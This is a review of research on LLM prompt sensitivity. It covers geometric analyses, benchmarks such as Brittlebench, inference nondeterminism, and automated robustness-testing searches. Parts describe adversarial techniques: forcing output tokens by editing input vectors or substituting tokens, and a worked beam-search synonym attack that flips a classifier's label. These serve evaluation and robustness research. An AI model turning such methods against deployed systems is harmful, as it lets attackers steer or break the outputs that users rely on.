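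The experiment is fairly direct evidence that wider vectors give an attacker more control over a language model, but width is not the only influence. Three models with vectors of 2,048 entries had κ values of 43, 78 and 128, and a Pythia model with 2,560 entries had a κ of 105. Fort's search also had no term that kept the changes small, so it measured how much an attacker can do with a vector, not how strongly the model reacts to a small change.

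People who can only type text have much less control. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort replaced input tokens one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. Forcing one output token took about 12 replacements, and forcing four took about 33, whereas altering one vector in the same model could force 24 output tokens. In most LLM-based software, users supply text, though Fort points out that some systems insert vectors directly, for example when they encode images or retrieved documents.

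### How far a rewording moves the vectors

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined harmless rewordings. They compared the vectors h_0 and h_1 that a model computes at the same layer for two prompts with the same meaning. Let Δh be the difference between the vectors. Let g be the gradient, which lists how fast the log probability of the correct answer changes as each entry of h_0 changes. If Δh is small, the log probability changes by about g · Δh. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

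|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖·‖Δh‖

Liu and Chu took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put each question into 12 templates. One template has only the question, the options and "Answer:", while others add phrases such as "Please address the following question". They ran the prompts through 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families.

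In Llama 3.2 3B, on the ARC Challenge science questions, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank in later layers, but not enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose. The bound trended upward in all 11 models.

For comparison, Liu and Chu trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Images of the same class moved closer together through the first three of the network's four stages. Liu and Chu conclude that smaller neural networks cluster similar inputs while LLMs disperse them. If right, this would support the claim that LLMs are more sensitive than older networks.

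However, the two sets of distances are on different scales. For ResNet, Liu and Chu first rescaled every vector to length 1. The distance between two such vectors is √(2 − 2·cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so it is never more than 2. A distance of 70 is impossible on that scale, so the language-model vectors cannot have been rescaled in the same way.

Without rescaling, the distance can grow just because the vectors get longer. Suppose two vectors each have length 5 and are 60° apart in an early layer, then each have length 100 and are 40° apart in a late layer. The raw distance rises from 5 to about 68, but the rescaled distance falls from 1 to 0.68. By the ResNet measure, the vectors have moved closer together. Such growth in length is plausible in an LLM because each layer adds its output to a running total. The raw distances therefore cannot show whether LLMs disperse similar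 prompts.

The near-zero starting distance is also partly a result of the set-up. An LLM predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, and several of the templates end in "Answer:". The last token of two such prompts starts with the same vector, whatever comes before it. The distance can then only grow as the layers bring in information from the rest of the prompt. The ResNet comparison uses photographs that differ from the start. ResNet's distances also rose again in its fourth stage.

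Liu and Chu also compared kinds of edit within the same model, where differences in scale matter less. They altered one to three words or characters of a prompt by adding typos, substituting synonyms, or changing the spacing, capitals or punctuation. In most cases typos moved the vectors furthest and synonyms moved them least. They attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits misspelt words differently.

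### Why a large bound can go with a small change

A high bound permits a large change in the output but does not require one. If θ now stands for the angle between g and Δh, the change is approximately

‖g‖·‖Δh‖·cos θ

With a gradient of length 0.1 and a distance of 70, the bound on the change in log probability is 7. If Δh points in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/64, and the log probability changes by only about 0.11. A rewording may not move the vector in a random direction, so the true change could be much larger. Determining it requires measuring the angle or the output.

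The derivation also assumes that Δh is small. Liu and Chu justify this by saying that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, but they measured distances of up to 70. Over such a distance, the terms that the linear approximation leaves out could be large, and the actual change might exceed the supposed bound. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

A change in log probability does not always mean a different answer either. Some of the templates neither end in "Answer:" nor ask for a letter, so the model may well continue with something other than A, B, C or D. Suppose A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 under one template, and 0.06 and 0.02 under another. The log probability of A falls by 2.3, but A is still three times as likely as B. This may be part of why, in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in token scores than the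 question did.

Liu and Chu found that, within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, the average difference in correctness between pairs of templates. This is only weak evidence that the bound tracks behaviour, because each family in the study has just two or three models.

Their steering test is more informative because it intervenes in the model. At a chosen layer, Liu and Chu replaced the vector from one prompt with the vector from the other and let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5 4B, on ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer originally differed by an average of 2.49 between two prompts. A difference of that size means that one prompt makes the answer about 12 times as likely as the other does. The later the replacement, the smaller the difference became:

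| Where the replacement took place | Average difference in log probability |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 |
| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 |

The same pattern appeared in all 11 models.

Replacing the vector did not reduce the difference to zero, probably because later layers also use the vectors of the other tokens, which still came from the original prompt. After a late replacement, fewer layers remain in which those tokens can reintroduce the difference.

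The test shows that wording affects the output through these vectors. Liu and Chu also take it as confirmation that the distance between vectors causes prompt sensitivity, but it cannot show whether the length of Δh or its direction is responsible. Replacing a vector removes the whole difference between the two, including the part in a direction that matters for the answer. A similar replacement would probably also make an older network's outputs more alike, so the test does not distinguish LLMs from older networks.

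### Systematic shifts in a few dimensions

Zhou and colleagues focus on the direction in which harmless changes move the vectors. They use the term perturbation-induced bias for the average shift described earlier, which keeps random changes from cancelling out. They found this bias in many features when they measured all 4,096 entries of the vector from which Llama 3.1 8B computes its token scores, on one task with random changes to the prompt's format.

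Zhou and colleagues bound the total shift by ε = C + c·γ·√(2n·ln(2m/φ)), where C is the largest bias over the m prompts and the second term allows for scatter around the average. They call ε the robustness radius. The name is a little misleading, because a smaller radius means that the feature stays closer to its original value.

This formula does not support Zhou and colleagues' argument that, when C is large, reducing γ (the limit on how steeply the feature responds) cannot by itself make a model robust. A perturbation that changes each of n coordinates by at most c has a length of at most c·√n, so the bias cannot exceed c·γ·√n. With m = 70 and φ = 0.05, values that Zhou and colleagues use in their experiments, the allowance for scatter is about four times that maximum. Reducing γ would also lower the limit on the bias.

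They give another version that replaces the steepness limit with the largest variance V of the shift:

ε = C + √(V·m/φ)

In this version, the bias can be the larger part if the perturbed prompts all shift the feature by nearly the same amount. How much the bias matters therefore depends on the measured shifts and variances.

A systematic shift can also move a score away from the decision boundary and make the model more accurate. Zhou and colleagues report that random format changes lowered the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which gives each class equal weight, on 16 of 24 classification tasks and raised it on the other eight. The largest loss was 55 percentage points and the largest gain was about 5.

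Losses of this size seem to conflict with Sutton and colleagues' work on image classifiers, in which random noise had little effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions that matter. They found that the features in each task effectively span only 4 to 5 principal components. With so few components, random effects cancel out much less, and a systematic shift has more influence.

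In the flat-boundary example from the previous section, a random perturbation drawn from within twice the attacker's distance almost never crossed the boundary with 3,072 dimensions, but would cross it about 10% of the time with five.

If Zhou and colleagues are right, typos and layout changes do harm because the features a task depends on occupy few dimensions, even though the model's vectors have thousands of entries. The usual claim is the opposite, that high dimension causes the harm.

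The evidence for this explanation is thin. Zhou and colleagues mention the figure of 4 to 5 components briefly, in a discussion of limitations, without a table or a description of how they counted. The number depends on how much of the variation one chooses to include. They also selected tasks for their main experiments on which perturbations reduced accuracy by more than 1%, so the figure may not be typical of other tasks.

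Low-dimensional data cannot be the whole explanation either. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural photographs of one class also have only 10 to 20 dimensions, yet image classifiers withstand noise. Pixel noise may matter less because it spreads over thousands of directions, most of which barely affect the label, while a rewording may move an LLM's features mainly along the few directions that the task uses. Researchers could test this by counting the directions in which many harmless rewordings move the features.

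### Internal changes behind an unchanged answer

An LLM may give the same answer to two prompts but compute it differently. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* looks for such differences by measuring how combinations of words affect the correct answer's score, v = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token.

The researchers mask some of the words and record the score for every combination that remains. In "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean a beginner. Their interaction is the part of the score that neither word produces alone. If the score is 1.5 with both words, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 0 with neither, the interaction is

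1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2

For a larger set of words S, the same calculation runs over every subset T:

I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|)·v(T)

The interactions and the score with every word masked add up exactly to the score of the full input. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, but most of the interactions are negligible, and the largest 3% to 5% were enough to reproduce the scores closely.

The researchers then made small changes to the template, such as different capitalization or separators, but kept the question and options the same. In one question, the model had to pick the animal that does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched its choice from the correct option, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

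Across the dataset, when the answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. In individual cases where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were still unstable, meaning they reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

Such changes can cancel out. For example, 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 and 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 both equal 1.5. A tester who compares only answers would miss these changes, and another small edit might change the interactions without canceling out.

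Any function of the masked inputs can be broken down into interactions in this way, so an exact match does not show that the network itself works by combining them. The calculation also magnifies small changes, because an interaction among k words combines 2^k scores. If each score shifts independently by a typical amount s, the interaction shifts by about s·√(2^k), which is 2s for two words and 32s for ten. This could explain at least part of the researchers' finding that interactions among many words were the least stable.

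They also compared 50 open models by the average relative change in their large interactions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, the same as if every large interaction had shrunk to less than a quarter of its size. The least steady, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75. Models with steadier interactions tended to give more consistent answers.

Within a model family, larger models were steadier. At least for this measure, this conflicts with the BASFuzz paper's claim that more parameters amplify sensitivity. Fine-tuning on instructions and adding solved examples to the prompt also made models steadier. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were less steady than models that use all of them, even when both used a similar number. The researchers suggest that changing the template may send the input through different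 parts of the network.

### From one token to a different text

A small calculation shows how a shift in the vectors can lead to a completely different reply. Suppose a shop uses an LLM to answer customers, and someone asks whether they can return a pair of shoes. The reply will begin with "Yes" or "Unfortunately". To keep the numbers short, let the final vector have only four entries:

h = (1.0, 0.5, 0.2, −0.8)

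Let u be the learned vector for "Yes" minus the one for "Unfortunately":

u = (0.6, −0.4, 0.5, 0.3)

The margin in favour of "Yes" is

u · h = 0.60 − 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.24 = 0.26

Now the customer makes a typo, which changes h by (−0.3, 0.3, −0.1, 0.1). The margin changes by

−0.18 − 0.12 − 0.05 + 0.03 = −0.32

This is more than the original margin, so "Unfortunately" now leads by 0.06. The result depends on the direction of the change. A change of (0.25, 0.375, 0, 0) has almost the same length but alters the margin by 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.

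If "Yes" and "Unfortunately" are the only two candidates and the temperature is 1, the probability of "Yes" falls from 56.5% to 48.5%. Software that draws tokens at random would output "Yes" slightly less often, while software that always takes the most probable token would switch to "Unfortunately" every time.

The model then continues from the word it has produced. After "Yes", it is likely to explain how to return the shoes, and after "Unfortunately", why the shop cannot take them back. The two inputs now differ by a word that reverses the meaning of the reply, so even a perfectly robust model would continue them differently, even if the typo has no further effect.

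How often a typo reverses the margin depends on the margin's size and on the average shift that typos cause. Suppose the shifts from different typos are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average shift is zero, a typo reverses a margin of 0.26 about 0.5% of the time. If the average shift is −0.2, it does so about 27% of the time. In either case, a typo would almost never reverse a margin of 2.

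Longer replies have more points where they can diverge. If a typo has a 1% chance of changing the most likely token at each step, independently, it changes a one-token label 1% of the time, but the chance of at least one change in a 200-token reply is about 87%. Many of these changes would swap one suitable word for another, but even those alter the text the model continues from.

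## Controlled experiments with harmless changes to questions

Researchers measure how often harmless changes alter an LLM's answers by asking it the same questions in several wordings and comparing the answers. They can do this without knowing what happens inside the network.

### Early findings

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and separators. Across 53 tasks and 320 formats, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 17.1 percentage points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5. On one task, the gap for LLaMA-2-70B was 87.6 points.

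The spread between the best and worst formats can only grow as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. A large spread therefore shows that some formats perform badly, but it is weaker evidence of how a typical format performs.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), summarises two other early studies. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues (2024) found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst result was 9.38%. Across the Llama-2-chat family, average performance rose with model size, but the standard deviation across prompts also rose slightly, from 0.133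 for the 7B model to 0.156 for the 70B model.

In Sadrieh's own experiments on four models, a single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability in individual examples came from the combination of template and example, so a template that helped with one question could hurt on another. This may explain why no one has found a wording that always works.

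### What Brittlebench changes

*Brittlebench*, which Romanou and colleagues revised in October 2026, covers more kinds of change than the early studies. They applied 15 kinds to six multiple-choice tests and ran eight models on the results. The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, drop common function words, or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
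- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question by changing its vocabulary, its syntax or anything it likes.

Some of these changes are larger than you would expect from their names. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of containing a typo. The extra-space setting gives each character a 10% chance of being followed by one to ten extra spaces, so a 200-character question ends up with about 20 gaps. A user who mistypes one word makes a much smaller change.

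An LLM judge checked 2,400 questions containing typos or dropped, merged or split words, and rated all but five (99.8%) as keeping all crucial information. Splitting "greater than", for example, can damage the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous. Its verdicts matched human verdicts in 94% of the cases that people also checked.

A question that passes the check may still be harder to read than the original. A person working quickly through a test with typos in half the words would probably make more mistakes too.

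### Difficulty and wording

Suppose a model answers four questions under four wordings, and a 1 marks a right answer:

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets 9 of the 16 answers right, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or about 0.246. The average variance within a question is 0.109, and the other 0.137 comes from differences between questions. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the within-question share, which here is 0.109/0.246, or 44%.

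They found that this share was about half for most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. The share depends on how many questions the model always gets wrong as well as on how many are unstable, so a share of half the variance does not mean that half the answers change. Suppose that 5 questions out of 100 are unstable, and the model answers each of them correctly for half of the wordings. If it always gets the other 95 right, the brittleness share is 51%. If it always gets 50 right and 45 wrong, the share is 5%, although the same number of questions are unstable.

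Wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Romanou and colleagues suggest that modern models have nearly saturated the test, so few stable differences in difficulty remain. This explanation fits the same arithmetic. Wording also accounts for most of the variance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There, guessing may be a better explanation for the weaker models, since a guessed answer can easily change when the wording does.

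### How far accuracy falls

For each model, Romanou and colleagues averaged the losses from the most harmful change in each of the four groups. The average loss was 2.58 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.13 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 11.45 for Llama 3.1 8B.

A plain average of the published results for all 15 changes gives drops of about 1.5, 4.1 and 4.7 points, in the same order. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly level by this measure. Two changes account for almost half of the Llama model's losses. Quotation marks lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points, which is the source of the headline figure of about 21%, and a persona lowered it by 14.8. Paraphrasing raised its accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The measure called the average drop is therefore closer to a worst-case measure than its name implies, though no one searched for the worst version of each question.

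The size of the drop in scores depended heavily on the kind of change. Extra spaces between characters lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points and typos lowered it by 4.3, whereas the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5 was an exception among the stronger models, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points under paraphrasing. Combining changes usually lowered scores further. On MMLU, some pairs reduced Qwen3 8B's accuracy by as much as 45%.

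Harmless changes can also reorder a leaderboard, because they affect some models more than others. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. One swap between neighbours is enough to count as a change, and it lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation barely moved the rankings, with an average correlation of 0.91, but quotation marks (0.67) and line breaks (0.63) reordered them substantially. Some models with close scores might also have swapped places on a second run of the original questions.

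### Model size and reasoning

Comparing sizes within one family gives a fairer test of scale than comparing models from different companies. The table shows accuracy on the original questions, the loss from the most harmful word-level and padding changes, and the average drop, all in percentage points:

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level loss | Padding loss | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
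| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 4.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 11.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.72 |

In both families, word-level changes reduce accuracy less in larger models. The difference is clearer as a share of the answers a model originally had right. With the worst word-level change, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 22% of them and the 70B model lost about 11%. With padding, the middle Qwen model did by far the worst, so losses in that family did not shrink steadily with size.

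Differences among the Qwen models could also depend on the choice of tests. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests, the 95% interval for the worst word-level loss was 5.0 to 17.5 points for the 4B model and 3.2 to 15.6 for the 32B model. Smaller runs on Gemma 3, Mistral and Phi-4 models gave broadly similar results, with word-level losses of about 3 to 6 points and padding losses of 8 to 18.

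The larger models in these families have wider vectors and more parameters. If either were the main cause of sensitivity to ordinary changes, word-level losses should grow with model size. They shrink modestly instead, although Cao and colleagues saw a slight rise in the older Llama-2-chat family. These results give little reason to think that scale causes the sensitivity, though scale evidently does not remove it.

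Reasoning before answering helped only a little. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on three of the most damaging word-level changes, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to work through a problem in steps. The changes lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without chain-of-thought prompting and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it. The prompting reduced the loss from 2.79 percentage points to 2.38, or by about 15%.

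The changes also lowered GPT-5's ratings of the reasoning by two to three points out of 100. Ratings were higher when the answers were correct. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects an answer mainly when the altered wording has not already damaged the reasoning. The ratings are consistent with that conclusion, but they show only a correlation with accuracy, and hard questions could lower both.

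This experiment tests one way of prompting one model. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning throughout, so its losses may be larger than they would be with more reasoning. The newest models in *Brittlebench* date from 2025, so its figures do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

### When identical inputs give different answers

An experiment on wording also needs a control in which the wording stays the same. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of runs with the original wording and 80% with a new one. If a tester runs each wording once, one answer will be right and the other wrong 26% of the time. But two runs of the original wording differ in the same way 18% of the time, so a tester without the control would wrongly attribute all of the differences to the wording.

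Answers often vary even when the question is unchanged, and random sampling of tokens is the most familiar source of this variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits variance much as Romanou and colleagues do, but runs each question repeatedly instead of rewording it. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, variation between runs was usually larger than variation from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeated runs.

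Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the most probable token instead of sampling, but some variation remains. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. If every result is rounded to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

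An LLM's scores come from very long sums, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and batch size affects how a graphics processor (GPU) divides up each sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that identical batches always give identical results. But users cannot control how many other people are sending requests, so the results they see vary.

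The AI company tested this by sending 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post about the experiment, reports 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens. All 1,000 outputs were identical when the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, according to a forum summary also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

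Yuan, Li and colleagues measured how much such rounding affects test scores in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). They ran four models at temperature zero in all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across these settings in a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers.

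That is an extreme case, because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Reasoning models also write long replies, which gives rounding more chances to change a token. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. "Have" became the more likely word, and the replies diverged.

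Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, examined where these reversals happen. They ran a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes occurred at steps where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3% of all steps had scores that close. No token changed when they repeated the runs without batching.

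A laboratory can miss the effect of batching by accident. In one test, batching changed the gap between the two best scores at more than half of the steps for texts of 256 tokens, but at none for texts of 512. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt whose output was the same alone and in three kinds of batch but differed from token 58 onwards in a batch of eight.

Rounding differences and rewording can both change an answer when the model's top options have nearly equal scores. An answer that changes because of rounding when the server is busy will therefore probably also change under some rewordings.

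### What single runs can establish

Romanou and colleagues set out the full calculation with three parts:

total variance = difficulty + effect of wording + run-to-run variation

Measuring the third part requires running each wording of each question several times. They ran each wording only once, so their estimate of the effect of wording also includes any variation between runs of the same wording, which makes it an upper bound. For example, if a model answers a question correctly half the time regardless of wording, running each wording once would probably give a mix of right and wrong answers. A question whose result depends entirely on wording could give the same mix.

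The drops in accuracy are better supported. Chance should raise some scores and lower others, and most of its effect cancels out over thousands of questions. Typos lowered average accuracy for all eight models, by between 4 and 10 points, which chance cannot plausibly explain. Smaller differences are less certain. For instance, padding with spaces raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 1.5 points, but without repeated runs no one can tell whether the padding helped. Taking the worst result in each group also tends to exaggerate the loss, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low.

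In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) searched for text they could delete from the solved examples in a prompt without changing the logic of the output. They kept a deletion only if a second run gave the same result. They could remove 65.3% of the characters on average, with about 86% for Llama 3.3 70B and about 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because they searched for harmless deletions, the result is little evidence about the effect of random ones, but it shows that a very large change to a prompt can leave the output's logic intact.

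### Comparing whole distributions

A more thorough approach is to collect many replies to each version of a prompt and test whether the two collections differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar do this in four steps in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025).

1. They draw the same number of replies to the original prompt and to the changed one.
2. A separate model turns every reply into a vector that reflects its meaning. They compute how similar the original replies are to one another, and how similar they are to the replies to the changed prompt.
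3. They measure the difference between these two sets of similarities. If the change has no effect, the difference should be small.
4. They shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and repeat the calculation. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01. A difference that large would be unlikely if the change had no effect on the replies.

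Rauba and colleagues applied the test to a healthcare question, telling the model to act in various roles. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the replies similar, and four others, such as comedian and child, to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, while five of the eight results for the other roles were significant. Among seven smaller models, 7 of 28 results for medical roles were significant, compared with the one or two that chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

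They conclude that smaller models are less robust, but their results are more mixed. Llama 3.1 8B reacted to three of the non-medical roles and none of the medical ones, just as GPT-3.5 did. Most of the unexpected effects came from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B. A statistically non-significant result also does not prove that a role had no effect, since a small sample of replies can miss a real difference.

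The method accounts for random variation between replies and needs no answer key. However, it cannot show whether a change made the replies worse, and its results depend on the model that produces the vectors. For a fixed set of exam questions, it would be simpler to ask each version of a question several times and compare how often the answers are right.

### How much comes from the scoring

The objection from *Flaw or Artifact?*, that rigid scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity, is strongest for multiple-choice questions. Researchers often score these by taking the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without reading a full reply. A template that leads the model to begin its reply with something other than an option can distort these probabilities, even if the full reply would have been right.

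With this kind of scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judged the meaning of the replies instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average rank correlation among four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, rankings were about as stable without the judge when the scoring rules recognised equivalent expressions, with a correlation of 0.96 for both methods.

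This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can create most of the apparent effect of a template on accuracy, but much weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, people also scored one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six tests under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others.

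The two results are compatible because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the total. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of Gemma 2's sampled questions were unstable. If 14% of 1,000 questions each had an even and independent chance of a right answer under every template, total accuracy would typically vary by only 0.6 points, even though a person who asked one of those 140 questions could get a right answer with one wording and a wrong answer with another. Batching may also account for some of the 27%, since setting the temperature to zero does not prevent its effects.

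The objection applies only partly to *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues let models write out a reply, which avoids the problem with option probabilities. But their scoring accepts an answer only inside a specific tag, so a model that gives the right letter elsewhere gets no credit.

Some of the results look like failures to use the tag. When the prompt included solved examples, padding with quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%. Random guessing would score roughly 20% to 25%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the program could read. The largest drops in the study are therefore the least reliable evidence that a model has misunderstood a question.

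In the reasoning experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out questions for which they could not extract an answer. Without chain-of-thought prompting, the three word-level changes still lowered the score by 2.79 points, compared with an average of 5.1 points in the main results. Missing answers may explain part of this gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the two calculations may weight the six tests differently.

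The two studies' results mostly agree where they tested similar changes. *Flaw or Artifact?* used reworded templates, and in *Brittlebench* the most harmful paraphrase lowered most models' scores by about one point or less, with GPT-5 the main exception. The larger losses in *Brittlebench* came from typos, extra spaces and padding, which *Flaw or Artifact?* did not test. Having an LLM judge rescore the replies to those altered prompts, with several runs for each wording, would show how much of the loss is real.

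A badly formatted answer can break a working program. On HumanEval, a test of code writing, word-level changes cut the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the damaged words into its code, writing "numbe r" where it needed "number", so the code did not run, though a judge might have recognised the intended logic. This result probably overstates the effect of harmless changes. HumanEval prompts contain the beginning of the code that the model must continue, so splitting a word there can break the code before the model starts. The check that the changes preserved meaning covered only the six multiple-choice tests, not HumanEval.

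## Automated search for inputs that change the answer

*Brittlebench* and similar experiments apply the same kinds of change to every question. The software-testing papers cited for the claim about dimension instead search for a harmful change to each input, so their results describe the worst case.

### The parts of a search

AORTA, the testing framework that Xiao and colleagues built for LLM-based software, treats robustness testing as a search problem with four parts:

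- The goal gives each candidate input a score. In AORTA the score is the model's stated confidence in the right label, and the search tries to lower it until the label changes.
- The permitted changes include replacing words with synonyms, inserting, deleting or swapping words and characters, and translating a text into another language and back.
- The constraints exclude unsuitable candidates. They can protect common function words, require a replacement to be the same part of speech, or limit how many words may change.
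- The search method decides which candidates to try next, using only the software's replies.

A tester can replace one part of a search method and keep the rest. Xiao and colleagues adapted 17 older methods to LLMs this way. The search may change the developer's prompt as well as the user's text.

### Adaptive Beam Search on one sentence

Xiao and colleagues call their own method Adaptive Beam Search (ABS). Suppose the model labels the film review "A slow film with a touching end" as positive, with a stated confidence of 0.80. For brevity, the search in this example does not change the prompt.

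ABS starts by ranking the words by influence. It replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and runs the model again. Confidence falls to 0.45 without "touching", 0.74 without "end" and 0.78 without "film", but rises to 0.90 without "slow". ABS therefore works through the words in the order "touching", "end", "film", "slow".

It looks up synonyms for "touching" in WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared meanings. "Affecting" lowers the confidence to 0.61 and "poignant" to 0.70. A greedy search would keep only "affecting", because it lowers the confidence more. A beam search keeps several candidates, called the beam, and with a width of two it keeps both words.

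The next word, "end", has five synonyms, so the two surviving versions produce ten candidates. ABS now adjusts the beam width b:

b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × (share of candidates that lowered the confidence)

Xiao and colleagues usually set the minimum beam width to 1 and the maximum to 6. If six of the ten candidates have a lower confidence than the version they came from, the new width is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. The beam is wider when more candidates lower the confidence.

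Every synonym for "film" raises the confidence slightly. An ordinary beam search would have to continue from these worse versions because it has already discarded the earlier ones. ABS stores the best version from any round and, in its backtracking step, puts it back into the beam in place of the worst candidate. Replacing "slow" with "dull" in the restored version makes the model answer "negative", and the search stops.

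| Word replaced | Best version in that round | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | A slow film with a touching end | 0.80 |
| touching | A slow film with a affecting end | 0.61 |
| end | A slow film with a affecting close | 0.54 |
| film | A slow movie with a affecting close | 0.57 |
| slow (after backtracking) | A dull film with a affecting close | 0.38 |

ABS skips function words, so it leaves "a" in front of "affecting", which makes the sentence ungrammatical. WordNet lists "dull" as a synonym for one sense of "slow", but "dull" is a harsher criticism of a film, so a person might also label the new sentence negative.

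### Best-first search and annealing

ABFS, a related method by Xiao and colleagues, uses best-first search. It keeps promising versions from all rounds in one queue and always continues from the version with the lowest confidence, so it can return to an older branch at any time. It considers only the 25 synonyms most similar to the original word, and it adjusts each word's rank using that word's recent scores.

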